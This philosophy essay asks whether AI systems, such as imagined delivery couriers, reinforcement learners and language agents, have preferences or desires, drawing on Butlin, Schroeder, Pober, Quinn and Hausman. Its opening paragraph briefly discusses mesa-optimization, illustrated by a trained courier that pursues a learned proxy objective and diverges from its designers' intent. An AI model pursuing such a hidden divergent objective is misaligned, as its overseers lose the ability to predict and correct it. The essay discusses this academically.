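Hubinger and colleagues also distinguished the objective a trained system uses in its search from the one its makers used to select it. In an interview with Hubinger, Filan (2021) introduced the subject as what happens when a learned model itself optimizes, perhaps for a different objective. Suppose the trained courier's network had learned to look for the route closest to six minutes. Medium takes exactly six minutes, Short differs from that by two minutes and Long by three, so the network would pick the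 best route from every menu in training. If repaving then cut Medium to three minutes, the designers' formula would give it −4, its best score yet, but the network would switch to Short because Short would now be closer to six minutes.

The definition has a weakness. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, gives each of a thousand labels a probability and outputs the most probable one. If the definition is read literally, this is a search through possible outputs for the one that scores best. AlexNet can't be excluded for being too simple, because the planning courier also just calculates numbers and takes the largest, and it has only three. Yet nobody supposes that AlexNet prefers to say "panda". Its numbers measure how likely a label is to be right, while the courier's are supposed to measure how good a route is, and the definition doesn't specify what makes a number measure one rather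 than the other.

### Learning what leads to what

Butlin also uses AlexNet as a counterexample to Dretske's account of action. During training, the network receives a picture and assigns probabilities to possible labels, and a procedure compares these with the correct label and adjusts the network. A pattern of activity that correlates with pandas comes to cause the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all of Dretske's conditions for action. It has a function, as a heart does, but it pursues no goal.

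According to Butlin, AlexNet is not sensitive to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the right answer to the current input, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward together with the next situation, which depends partly on what the system just did. To do well over a series of steps, the system has to learn which actions give access to later rewards.

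Butlin explains how this works with Q-learning, a method behind a 2015 system that reached human-level scores on Atari games. Suppose a courier in a kitchen can leave at once, which earns 2 and ends the delivery. It can also fetch a lid first, which earns −1, and then deliver hotter soup, which earns 8. It starts with an estimated value of 0 for every action, and after each step it corrects the estimate for the action it took by

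reward + γ × (estimate for the best next action) − (current estimate).

Let the discount factor γ be 0.5, and let the courier apply each correction in full. The first time it fetches the lid, the correction is −1 + 0 − 0, so the estimate for fetching drops to −1. It then delivers the soup, and the estimate for delivering with a lid rises to 8. The next time it fetches the lid, the correction is −1 + 0.5 × 8 − (−1) = 4, which raises the estimate for fetching to 3. Leaving at once is worth only 2, so the courier now fetches the lid despite the immediate loss, because it can then deliver the soup with a lid.

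On Butlin's account, a system is an agent if it produces some of its outputs selectively as a result of learning, and if that process is sensitive to instrumental value. Butlin means this to describe minimal agency, which distinguishes the simplest agents from things that are not agents.

| System | How it comes to choose as it does | Agent? |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Learns the right label for each picture | No |
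| Q-learning system | Passes credit for rewards back to earlier actions | Yes |
| R-Max | Learns a model of its environment and looks several steps ahead | Yes |
| Planner | Looks ahead using a model that a programmer supplied | No |
| Bandit learner | Learns which option pays best, but can't affect what it faces next | No |
| Mimic | Copies a reinforcement learner by supervised learning | No |

None of the couriers qualifies as an agent by Butlin's standard. The table courier has learned nothing, and the planning courier plans with a model it was given. The trained courier is close to a bandit learner, because each delivery was a single choice with a single score, so it never had to learn that one action can make another possible. If its task had included the lid, it would have become an agent. It would still be one now that its training is over, because Butlin counts "frozen" systems as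 agents on the grounds that the right kind of learning still explains what they do.

The mimic is the most debatable case, since it could behave exactly like the agent it copies. Butlin accepts that the difference between them lies in their histories. He argues that an account that considered only the moment of choice would have trouble separating AlexNet from the Atari player, since neither reasons much before producing an output. That is a fair reason to consider history when explaining why a system acts as it does, though the distinction does not help predict what the two networks will do.

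Minimal agency also does not require a represented objective in Sterelny's sense. Monte Carlo control, one method that passes Butlin's test, averages the total reward that followed each action and never represents which situations the action led to. By contrast, the planning courier has an objective and predicted results in its memory but learned neither.

*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin 2023) distinguishes several forms of agency. Ordinary reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for the minimal form. Systems that use a model of their environment to search forward are capable of something more, which "may reasonably be called action for reasons". Suppose a soup courier learns to fetch a lid, which keeps the soup hotter. A Q-learning courier fetches the lid because it has assigned a high value to fetching. That value is high because the lid kept the soup hotter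 in the past, but the courier needn't represent that connection. A courier with a model represents that fetching leads to having a lid and that having a lid leads to a better delivery, and it fetches the lid because of this. If it learned that the lids had run out, it could stop going for them without first making several wasted trips.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions as the essential property of agency. By that standard the planning courier may well be an agent after all, since it has an expected delay and risk for each route.

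### Whose objective is it?

A sceptic could grant that the planning courier contains an objective and still say that the objective belongs to the people who typed it in. One way to take this worry seriously is to require that agents learn, as Dretske does. Dennett objected in 1991 that it was unclear why evolution or design couldn't play the same role as learning. Butlin answers that without the requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He also suggests that agents need some independence from what their designers knew, but admits that the learning requirement needs more defence. Dretske once wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin notes that this is strange, because Dretske had already discussed artificial networks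 that learn.

An objective's origin doesn't settle whose it is now. People get their taste for sugar from natural selection and many of their ambitions from their parents, and the tastes and ambitions are still theirs. An objective can also outlast its designers' wishes, but that can't be what makes it the machine's own. If the designers decided that each percentage point of risk should lower a route's score by 0.7 instead of 0.2, they would want the courier to take Long, at −9, over Medium, at −9.5. The courier would keep taking Medium until someone updated the formula. But the table courier would keep taking Medium too, and a printed timetable that recommended Medium would still recommend it.

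Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) suggest a more precise test in *AI Wellbeing*. A marionette could perform movements as complex as any person's, but we wouldn't say it has beliefs or desires. They think this is because the explanation of each movement depends on the puppeteer's mental states about that movement. The same condition excludes characters in a novel, whose author works out what each of them would do, and companies. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and the lawyer does so with beliefs about what Microsoft is doing. Guala's hiring committee would presumably fail the test for the same reason, although Guala could reply that the committee's preferences were never supposed to be mental.

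The table courier is like a marionette with a long delay between the pull and the movement. Its designers worked out that Medium was best for a given menu, and they entered Medium in that row because they wanted the courier to take it. Their belief about the menu covers this Tuesday's delivery, even though they had no beliefs about that delivery in particular. A table that a program filled in and nobody read is a more awkward case. No one would have had a belief about any row, so the courier would pass the test, even though the list in its memory would be exactly the same.

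The planning courier passes more convincingly. Its designers wanted quick, safe deliveries and thought the formula would produce them, but each choice depends on the day's figures and the courier's own comparison. With enough routes, its choice might surprise them. The trained courier also passes, because a program scored its choices and nobody needed an opinion about any of them. If people had instead labelled the right route for each menu and trained the network to copy the labels, every choice would come from someone's belief about which route the courier should take.

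Passing the test proves little by itself, since a stone rolling downhill also passes. It removes one reason to attribute the preferences to someone else, but does not show whether the system has any.

### What counts as explicit

An objective seems most explicit when it is written in a file that people can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, which combine a large language model with files of memories, plans and goals. In Smallville, a simulated town from 2023, one agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are states that have meanings and causal powers, and that largely behave in the ways everyday psychology describes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that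 the stored sentences meet this description, and that the agent's language of thought is therefore English.

But a sentence can be legible without working as a goal. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides on the debate, Butlin replied in 2024 that representing a goal is not enough for desiring it. The language model must use the sentence in practical reasoning, to select actions that serve the goal. A model trained to predict text might instead use the sentence as a clue to what kind of text comes next, and write what a party planner would plausibly write. For a while, both uses could produce the same invitations. Butlin also requires that a system acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together, whereas designers fixed the Smallville agents' goals. The planning courier also fails this second condition, though it has only one formula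 and so has little to reconcile.

The objective doesn't have to be written in a readable form either. A neural network has no line of code containing "0.2 × risk", but the risk of a spill on a route might correspond to a pattern of activity across thousands of its units. Brains presumably work more like this than like the planning courier, so a theory that required a written formula would imply that people have no preferences. The pattern can count as part of a represented objective if it plays the right role. Shifting it towards the values that go with high risk should make the network avoid that route on every menu that includes it.

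This role separates a fact that a system uses from one that an analyst can only decode. On any morning when at least two routes are open, an engineer who has the designers' notes and sees which of the table courier's rows is active can always state the chosen route's score correctly, −7 if the row lists Medium and −8 if it lists Short. The engineer could decode the number of letters in the route's name the same way. The courier uses neither the score nor the letter count, so it keeps taking Medium even when that route becomes dangerous.

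Accurate decoding is therefore weak evidence that a network has an objective, because a network that has learned only "take Medium if it's open" also has states that correlate perfectly with the scores. An engineer has to change the state and see whether the choices change accordingly, as researchers now do in experiments on brains and networks. Dretske would also require that the state acquired its influence because of what it indicates, and checking this takes some knowledge of how the network was trained.

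### The verdict on the couriers

On this view, the table courier has no preferences, and giving it a row for every possible combination of delays and risks wouldn't change that. The planning courier does have preferences, unless an objective has to come from learning. Its preferences concern minutes and percentages, and it has them because it computes a score from those quantities and acts on it.

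The trained courier also has preferences if its network estimates the delay and risk of each open route and compares the results. If the network instead maps the input "Medium is open" directly to the choice of Medium, the courier has no preferences. Nothing in its training favoured a network that makes the estimates over one that doesn't.

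## Desire as learning from reward

A represented objective guides a system's choices, but the philosopher Timothy Schroeder holds that the essential role of desire is to drive learning. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and, with Nomy Arpaly, *In Praise of Desire* (2014), he argues that to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, meaning something that triggers a particular kind of learning. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, agrees that desires are states of the brain's reward system but places them in a different part of it. In many reinforcement learners the corresponding parts are separate pieces of software, so the two theories can attribute different desires to the same machine.

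### Why learning?

People usually act to get what they want, enjoy getting it, and become more likely to repeat whatever got it for them. Schroeder thinks only the third of these connections is essential to desire. His argument treats desire like water, which we recognize because it is clear and drinkable, but which is water because it is H₂O. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder thinks the familiar signs of desire have a single common cause in the brain, the reward system that releases dopamine. This system itself produces a form of unconscious learning, so Schroeder concludes that desire is a matter of driving such learning.

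On this theory, someone who desires a thing is "so organized" that representing it would contribute to a reward signal. Pober compares this state to a light bulb wired to a switch, which is ready to light up even while it is off. That is why people still have desires when they are asleep. The theory concerns intrinsic desires, which are for things wanted for their own sake.

Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If his brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, he will be more likely to repeat the step. On their theory, he wants the smile or something it signifies, such as his partner's approval.

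The same signal can change perception. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan describes an experiment in which researchers played rats a tone and then stimulated the brain areas that release dopamine. The rats' hearing areas reorganized to process that tone better, but not if the researchers had blocked the dopamine receptors there. Tan also uses a study of hospitalized heroin users to distinguish reward from pleasure. The users pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to keep receiving a dose of morphine that users in another study had rated worthless, but they would not do this for salt water.

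Schroeder partly intended the theory to handle Warren Quinn's Radioman, who is disposed to turn on radios but need not treat a playing radio as a reward. But Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Three Faces of Desire* identifies a weak step in the argument for the theory. In ordinary speech, a reward is something people work for or deserve, and perhaps must want, whereas in psychology it is whatever reinforces behaviour. A theory of reinforcement reveals the nature of desire only if these two senses refer to the same thing. The review adds that dopamine signals also respond to novelty and uncertainty, and that 14% of midbrain dopamine neurons fire in response to unpleasant stimuli such as pain.

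### The reward prediction error

The learning signal depends on the difference between the reward that an animal receives and the reward that it expected:

error = reward received − reward expected

Suppose a monkey has never tasted apple juice, so its reward system predicts a reward of 0 from the first cup. The juice is worth 8, so the error is 8. If the system corrects its prediction by half of each error, it will predict 4 for the second cup, 6 for the third and 7 for the fourth. As the prediction approaches 8, the error approaches 0, and the monkey has almost nothing left to learn from the juice, even though it is as rewarding as before.

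Wolfram Schultz and colleagues observed something like this in 1992, in an experiment that Pober recounts. Monkeys received apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first, their dopamine activity jumped when the juice arrived. Once they had learned the task, it jumped when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. To cover both cases, the formula has to include changes in what the animal expects to receive later:

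error = reward now + reward expected next − reward expected before

The Q-learning courier made this correction when it learned to fetch a lid for its soup, except that it also discounted later rewards.

| Event | Reward now | Expected next | Expected before | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, before learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Juice, before learning | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Light, after learning | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
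| Juice, after learning | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

A learner can therefore improve its predictions before it finds out what happens. In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) illustrates this with a weather forecaster who on Monday gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, but on Tuesday lowers it to 60%. By Tuesday, the forecaster can already learn to make lower forecasts on Mondays like that one.

### Marge and the frog legs

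Schroeder and Arpaly identify desires with the part of the system that registers received reward. Pober thinks this gives the wrong result for Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and is sure she will hate them. She tries some at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. Homer has the opposite experience. He remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet.

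In the formula, Marge's reward system expected 0 and received, say, 6, while Homer's expected 6 and received 0. On the original theory, Marge desired frog legs all along and Homer did not desire the Milky Way. Most people would say that Marge acquired her desire at dinner and that Homer wanted the bar until he bit into it. Pober's revision fits this judgment, because it holds that to desire something is to expect, through the reward system, that it will be rewarding. Merely believing that it will be pleasant isn't enough.

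Pober admits that the original theory can accommodate these cases. Marge may always have desired things that taste like chicken, without knowing that frog legs do. Homer may have desired a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would still have it.

Timing is a bigger problem for the original theory. A desire is supposed to explain why someone tries to get something, but the system registers the reward only once they have it. The expectation comes early enough to make Homer unwrap the bar.

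Arpaly and Schroeder considered and rejected this alternative because predictions, unlike desires, can be true or false. Pober replies that beliefs and desires can have the same content but differ in how we should respond when the world doesn't match it. If tomorrow turns out cloudy, someone who believed it would be sunny should give up the belief, while someone who wanted it to be sunny should use a weather-controlling machine, if they have one. This reply is only partly convincing, because a reward system lowers its expectations after a disappointment, much as a person should give up a false belief. But people also stop wanting things that keep disappointing them, so perhaps desires are like predictions in this respect.

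The two versions have different consequences for addiction. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that an addict's reward system overestimates how rewarding the drug will be, and that this adds a motivating force beyond the addict's desire for it. They conclude that addicts are less to blame for what they do than people whose desires are really that strong. On Pober's version, the inflated expectation is itself the desire, so this particular excuse fails.

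### Reward functions and value functions

In a reinforcement learner, received reward comes from the reward function, which scores the machine's behaviour, and expected reward corresponds to the learned value function, which estimates future scores. The original theory therefore locates the machine's desires in the reward function, and the revision locates them in the value function.

The Q-learning courier shows that a reward can change before the estimates learned from it do. The courier has learned to fetch a lid, at a cost of 1, because delivering soup with a lid earns 8. Suppose that one night the designers change the reward for delivering with a lid to 0. On the original theory, the courier's desire for such deliveries disappears overnight. But its estimates are still 3 for fetching the lid and 2 for leaving at once, so it fetches the lid the next morning. That delivery lowers its estimate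 for delivering with a lid to 0, and a second trip lowers its estimate for fetching to −1. It starts leaving without the lid only after that second trip. If we want desires to explain what the courier does on those two trips, we should look for them in its estimates.

Even so, this courier may not satisfy Pober's definition, which requires the system itself to link the thing desired with the cues that predict it, as the monkey's brain links the light with juice. The Q-learning courier needn't have such a link, unlike a courier with a model of its environment.

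In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes describes an agent that starts with no desires. A separate process, which he calls a little demon, keeps editing the agent's desires to match the reward signal. If the agent has "10 points of desire" for a situation that turns out to bring a reward of −5, the demon changes the agent's desires to reduce the discrepancy. The demon doesn't understand the world or what the desires mean. It follows rules of thumb, such as adjusting the appeal of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

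The demon stands for the learning procedure, and the desires for the value function and a learned model of immediate rewards. The agent uses both the value function and the model to plan. It can't evaluate the reward function on imaginary cases, so it can learn what is rewarding only from experience. Byrnes argues that such an agent is generally trying to do something, but usually not to maximize its reward signal.

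This picture fits the revision better than the original theory, under which the desires would lie in the standard the demon uses for its edits. It also makes sense of how people feel about changes in their own desires. Byrnes wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would care very much about gradually ceasing to love his children. A defender of the original theory could reply that desires belong to the whole organism, which includes the agent and the demon. This is reasonable for an animal, since both are in the same brain, but for a machine we have to decide whether the designers' code is part of the system.

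### Is the reward function part of the machine?

Textbooks on reinforcement learning treat reward as coming from outside the agent. They count everything the agent can't change at will as its environment, which, as Haas notes, often includes parts of the agent's own body. This convention is useful for designing algorithms, but we can't use it to determine where a mind ends.

Haas describes a puzzle that Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield call the paradox of reward. A video game awards points, but an animal gets only sensations from the world, such as the taste of an apple, and must somehow assign them a reward itself. Researchers don't agree on how it does this, and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, still asks what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in us.

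Schroeder's definition requires a system's own representations to contribute to its learning signal. Juan's partner provides the smile, but Juan's own brain represents it and turns it into a learning signal. Now suppose a person watches a courier's deliveries and presses a button to reward the good ones. The person's judgment that the soup arrived hot produces the signal, and the courier may have no representation of hot soup. This arrangement is therefore no evidence that the courier desires hot soup.

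An automatic scoring program is a harder case. If it runs on the courier's own computer and reads the delay and risk from the courier's memory, there is little reason to exclude it just because people wrote it. A program that runs on a distant server and uses its own records is more like the person with the button.

### Desires after training

The designers of many systems eventually switch off the learning. A temporary pause needn't end a system's desires. If the trained courier's designers had stopped its training for a weekend, the system would still have been organized so that a good delivery would produce a reward signal once training resumed. When they later deleted the scoring program, they removed that organization. On the original theory, the courier would then have lost any desires it had, although it would go on making the same deliveries.

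In *Is "desire" a natural kind term?* (2005), Neil Sinhababu, blogging as Neil the Ethical Werewolf, uses a similar case against Schroeder. The Unconditionable are imaginary creatures who are born able to do everything that people have to learn through reward, and reward never changes them. They have a state that leads them to do whatever they believe will bring about a certain result. They feel disappointed if they fail and happy if they succeed. It seems obvious that they have desires, so desire can't require the capacity to learn from reward. But this seems obvious partly because they have feelings, so the case gives less support to the claim that a courier with no feelings keeps its desires after training.

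Pober's revision gives a less definite result for a system that has stopped learning. Such a system can keep its value function and still expect one route to be more rewarding than another, which satisfies the first half of Pober's account, that desiring is expecting reward. The second half identifies the desire with a standing readiness to treat cues as the basis for a learning signal, and the system no longer has a learning signal.

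One could relax Schroeder's theory to require only that past learning shaped the system's choices. Haas holds that values the mind assigned earlier can guide a choice even if it assigns none at that moment. But that change to Schroeder's theory would be large, because in it desires drive learning and need not result from it. For example, a newborn's desire for warmth could teach it to move towards its mother even though nothing had taught it to want warmth.

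Some networks are trained without a value function. A simple training procedure can make each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it, without predicting reward. On the revised theory, such a network never had desires, unless it developed its own way of predicting reward. It is less clear what the original theory implies, because the procedure uses received reward but doesn't compare it with an expectation. Schroeder leaves the exact nature of reward to mathematical theories of learning, and those theories cover procedures that make this comparison and procedures that don't.

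Tan discusses a design with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value, and concludes that such systems can plausibly have desires. After training, the designers can usually delete the critic without changing what the actor does. According to the revision, deleting it could remove the system's desires.

### From reinforcement learning to desire

Haas makes the broader claim that the mind is fundamentally evaluative. Besides representing how things are, it continually rates them as better or worse, and these ratings help determine what we notice, remember and do. For example, when researchers show a different image to each eye, people see the images alternately, and an image associated with a reward tends to appear first or for longer. People are also better at remembering to do something later if they will be paid for it. Patients with Parkinson's disease,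 which damages the reward system, tend to be worse at this kind of remembering.

This evaluation happens automatically, below the level of the person's actions and thoughts. Haas doesn't equate it with desire and leaves their relationship to later work. Haas also rejects the stronger view that evaluation comes before all other mental processes, because that view would be too hard to test. The evidence supports the claim that brains evaluate by something like reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that every program that uses reinforcement learning has a mind, although it suggests how designers could build evaluation into a program.

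Patrick Butlin's chapter "Desire in AI", forthcoming in a handbook on the philosophy of desire, considers arguments for and against attributing desires to various AI systems. According to the summary on PhilPeople, chatbots seem to express desires, many systems arguably pursue goals, and many learn in ways similar to those associated with desire in humans and animals. Butlin adds that cases from AI can help evaluate proposed conditions for desire.

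A simple program that controls a lift is a good test case. The lift waits on either the ground floor or the top floor. The program stores a number for each floor, estimating how likely the next passenger is to call from there, and sends the lift to the floor with the higher number. It gets a reward of 1 if the next passenger calls from that floor and 0 if not, then moves the number for that floor halfway towards the reward. The program therefore receives rewards, predicts them and learns from the difference. If that is enough for desire, a program only a few lines long can have a desire to be near passengers.

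Sinhababu makes the same point with the Creatures of Habit, imaginary beings who have reward systems like ours but perform only unintentional tics. If a tic happens to precede something they represent as a reward, they perform it more often, but they never do anything because they believe it will bring about that reward. Sinhababu denies that they have desires, but Schroeder's theory implies that they do. It even implies that a creature unable to move or feel could desire sunny days, if it could represent them and learn in the right way.

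A defender of this view could require that the system be able to misrepresent its rewards, or that its learning affect perception and thought as widely as dopamine does. Either condition might exclude the lift. But then learning from reward is only part of what makes something a desire, and the defender has to use the added condition to explain why the lift has no desires.

The theory could also be made too narrow. A commenter on Sinhababu's post imagines psychologists defining belief so that it requires a common human error, such as expecting black after a run of red at roulette. Creatures much like us who didn't make the error would then have no beliefs, which is absurd. A definition of desire that mentioned dopamine would be too narrow in the same way. Pober and Tan avoid this by defining the reward system by what it does, so that a computer could have one.

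This makes it possible to apply the theory to machines, but weakens the argument for doing so. Schroeder identified desire with reward learning because, in human brains, reward learning seemed to explain action and pleasure as well. In a machine, the learning procedure may cause no pleasure, and another part of the program may produce all the actions. We then can no longer use the comparison with water to decide which part to call desire.

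### Which couriers learned from reward?

The table courier has no desires on either version of the theory, because it has never learned anything. The planning courier has none either, although its formula determines every choice it makes. Even if it corrected its risk figures after each spill, it would be learning facts about the campus, and the formula would not drive that learning.

The trained courier has a better claim to desire because of its past. On the original theory, it desired fast, safe deliveries during training if the scoring program was part of the system and that program's representations of delay and risk produced the learning signal. Pober's version also requires the courier to have predicted its scores. It may never have done that, because its training only made high-scoring choices more likely.

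In either case, the strict theory implies that the courier has had no desires since its designers deleted the scoring program. If they reinstalled the program and resumed training, the courier might regain its desires even if all its deliveries stayed the same.

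## Preference as evaluation, feeling or having something at stake

None of the accounts so far requires a chooser to see anything good in what it chooses. Many philosophers think the accounts therefore leave out something essential to wanting, and they often argue for this with the example of a man who can't pass a silent radio without turning it on.

### Radioman

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that makes him try, other things being equal, to turn on a radio whenever he sees one that is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. The state is nothing more than this disposition. Philosophers call the man in this state Radioman.

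Quinn concluded that Radioman's state helps explain why he turns on a radio but doesn't make the act sensible, even when he loses nothing by it. To get from this conclusion about reasons to one about desire, we need another premise, which Smithies states explicitly in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*: anyone who wants something for its own sake has some reason to pursue it. Someone who likes gin better than vodka has a reason to order gin, although it would be outweighed if they learned that the gin contained gasoline. Radioman has no reason at all to turn on radios, so he doesn't want to, despite being disposed to do whatever he thinks will turn them on. If this is right, a disposition that works together with beliefs isn't enough for desire. The case doesn't show that desire can exist without such a disposition, and it leaves open what Radioman lacks.

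A defender of dispositions can reject the added premise, as some philosophers do, and say that Radioman has a pointless desire. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker give a more interesting reply in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017). They argue that if Radioman did think it good for radios to be on, we would find that opinion as baffling as his behaviour, so adding an evaluation doesn't make him any easier to understand. They suggest that he has a mere urge, without the wider dispositions that can accompany a desire, such as a tendency to make long-term plans. If a man kept his Saturdays free for turning on radios and carried a map of the shops that sell them, he would be very odd, but it would be hard to deny that he wanted something.

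Graham Oddie, in another chapter, compares Radioman with Radiowoman, who also turns on radios, but does so because a radio that is on seems good to her. She feels satisfied when she hears it start. As Lauria and Deonna point out, an act can be odd and still be justified from the agent's point of view. It would make little sense for Radiowoman to walk past a silent radio, given how things seem to her. Oddie admits that her reason may not survive much scrutiny. If she learned that a demon had planted the attraction in her, she would have no more reason to trust it than a familiar optical illusion.

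Both sides therefore agree that Radioman's state lacks some connection with the rest of him, but disagree about whether plans or evaluations should supply it. The planning courier is uncomfortably like Radioman, because its formula makes it take whichever route scores highest and nothing else in the machine bears on whether speed and dry lids are worth pursuing.

### What Hausman means by "evaluation"

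Daniel Hausman defines preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations, which sounds like exactly what Radioman lacks. It turns out to require much less.

A preference ranks one alternative against another. Someone can want both a swim and an ice cream, but to prefer the swim she has to rank it above the ice cream.

Preference is subjective because it ranks the alternatives as the chooser understands them. Decancq, in *Taking Preferences Seriously*, repeats Hausman's example of Romeo, who takes poison in the tomb because he thinks Juliet is dead. Romeo prefers death to life without her, the only alternative he believes he has. This doesn't mean he prefers death to eloping with her, which he could in fact have done.

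"Total" means that the ranking includes everything that influences the choice, apart from beliefs and constraints. If Jill ranks a beach holiday and a visit to her uncle only by how much she would enjoy them, her ranking is partial, because she also cares about her uncle, who would be glad to see her. In everyday English, she might say that she would prefer the beach but ought to see her uncle. But if she freely chooses the visit, she prefers it in Hausman's sense. A total ranking may still rest on a whim or on ignorance.

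Hausman calls preferences "evaluations". The philosopher Erik Angner took him to mean that people arrive at their preferences by weighing every relevant consideration, and objected that nobody does this. Hausman replies that nobody could, and that he never meant it. He uses the word only to say that preferences are rankings that influence choices, and implies nothing about where a ranking came from, how stable it is or whether it makes sense.

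By this standard Radioman may well prefer radios to be on, since his urge influences what he does and Hausman counts every such influence as part of the ranking. The planning courier nearly meets the standard too. Its scores rank the routes, it uses the figures in its memory whether or not they are true, and apart from those figures and the closures, everything that affects its choice does so through the score. Its formula also has the structure of multi-attribute utility theory, which Hausman discusses. Decancq explains that Hausman separates final preferences, among the alternatives themselves, from distal preferences, among their properties and consequences. The theory derives final preferences from distal ones by assigning values to an option's attributes, as the courier does with minutes and risk.

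Hausman would still exclude the courier, because he treats the rankings in his account as mental states and limits the account to people. But that limit requires a theory of what makes a state mental, which his four-word definition doesn't provide. Decancq raises a related worry about people, that deriving final preferences from distal ones leaves open where the distal ones come from. In the courier's case, the source is the value 0.2 that somebody typed in.

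### Seeing something as good

A more demanding kind of evaluation would present its object as good. The simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tentatively traces to Socrates, is that to desire something is to believe that it is good. This view has trouble explaining ordinary lapses, such as wanting to tell a joke while knowing that you shouldn't. David Lewis also found a formal problem with the idea that a rational person is motivated to bring something about exactly to the extent that she believes it good. Within a familiar version of decision theory, the idea leads to inconsistency, because new evidence changes beliefs in one way and motivation in another. Defenders have since tried to avoid this inconsistency by reformulating the idea.

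Oddie and Dennis Stampe hold instead that to desire something is for it to appear good. A fourth drink can look good to someone who knows it would be a mistake, just as two lines can look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. Sergio Tenenbaum defends a related view in *Appearances of the Good* (2007), on which a desire presents its object as good from a particular perspective, and judging it good all told is a further step. On Stampe's account, desires give us reasons because they are appearances of goodness, in the way that seeing a red door gives us a reason to believe the door is red. Oddie notes that this view of desire does not presuppose that anything really has value, since every appearance of goodness could be an illusion.

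Döring and Eker object that most desires aren't experiences. A woman who wants a long and healthy life still wants it in dreamless sleep, when nothing appears to her. In the same book, Daniel Friedrich replies in effect that unconscious desires depend on their links with conscious episodes in which a person feels that she needs the thing. A second difficulty is that something can look good to us without our desiring it. For example, it would have been good if Mozart had lived longer, but we can now only wish that he had, not desire it.

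The objection to the appearance view that matters most for machines concerns rats. Rats plainly want to get away from cats, but according to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that they represent anything as good or bad. A defender of the view could say that the cat looks bad to the rat in a sense that requires no concept of badness. But then the defender has to explain why Long, at −9, doesn't look worse than Medium to the planning courier in the same sense. If the defender insists on a richer sense, the view may imply that neither the rat nor the courier has desires. Unlike a person, the courier has a single verdict on each route, so a route can't look good to it while it judges the route to be bad.

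### Evaluating one's own wants

Charles Taylor's essay "What Is Human Agency?" (1977) describes a kind of evaluation even further from anything in the courier. Someone deciding between a pastry and a swim may just ask herself which she wants more. Taylor calls a person who only ever does this a simple weigher. A strong evaluator also asks whether her wants are worthy of her. She might keep a cutting remark to herself because it would be spiteful, even though she would enjoy making it.

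The planning courier is literally a simple weigher, and it can't come to think that its focus on minutes is petty. This would count against its having preferences only if preferring required strong evaluation. Taylor's distinction gives us no reason to think it does, because he treats simple weighing as a weak form of evaluation. A person who takes the pastry without a second thought still prefers it. Strong evaluation is more plausible as an account of what is distinctive about people than as a requirement for having preferences.

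Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that we value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. We love some things, respect others, and merely use others. A man may happily swap his car for a better one but be appalled by an offer to do the same with his dog. On her view, our concern for states of affairs generally depends on our caring about people, animals and things. If the man's dog is ill, for example, he prefers that it recover because he loves it.

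The courier values things only by subtracting points, and it has no attitude to the person waiting for the soup. An economist might reply that a single ranking can record the results of loving, respecting and using. Anderson would answer that the ranking omits what made the choices reasonable. That seems right about the dog but less plausible for tea and coffee, since someone can prefer one drink without having any deeper attitude to either.

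### Fitting in with other aims

Patrick Butlin draws a different lesson from Radioman. In "The agency in language agents", he uses the case to argue that systems such as the Smallville party planner probably lack desires. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin accepts that the Smallville residents are agents that represent their goals. But Radioman has a state that combines with his beliefs to produce action, and that state seems to fall short of desire because it is cut off from his other concerns. Butlin therefore adds two conditions, that a system must use its goals in practical reasoning and must acquire and revise them in ways that tend to make them fit together.

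Reasoning counts as practical here if the process that selects actions succeeds or fails according to whether the actions serve the goal. Whether models trained to predict text have also acquired this function is an empirical question. The planning courier is easier to assess, provided that designers can give a process its function. If an arithmetic error sent the courier down Long, its selection process would have failed to perform that function.

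The other condition concerns history. In people, several processes work at once to make desires fit together. Shared reward signals shape all our desires, and the frustration of wanting incompatible things pushes us to give one of them up. Our activities strengthen some desires and let others fade, and on reflection we endorse some and suppress others. A woman who wants to be a concert pianist and also wants never to practise will probably not want both for long. The Smallville residents reflect on their memories but not on their goals.

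An optimizer that revises its own objective function might seem to pass. Suppose an engineer builds a courier that starts with the usual formula, then raises the penalty per percentage point of risk by 0.1 each time a customer complains about a spill and lowers it by 0.1 each time one complains about a delay. Once the courier has had five more complaints about spills than about delays, the penalty is 0.7, high enough to make it switch from Medium to Long.

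The standard for this revision never changes. Although the courier seems to revise one aim in light of others, we could equally say that it has always had the single objective of balancing two kinds of complaint, and that the penalty is a means to it. The engineer could let the courier revise the rule about complaints as well, but it would need a standard for that, and if the new standard is also fixed, we could again say that the courier has a single objective.

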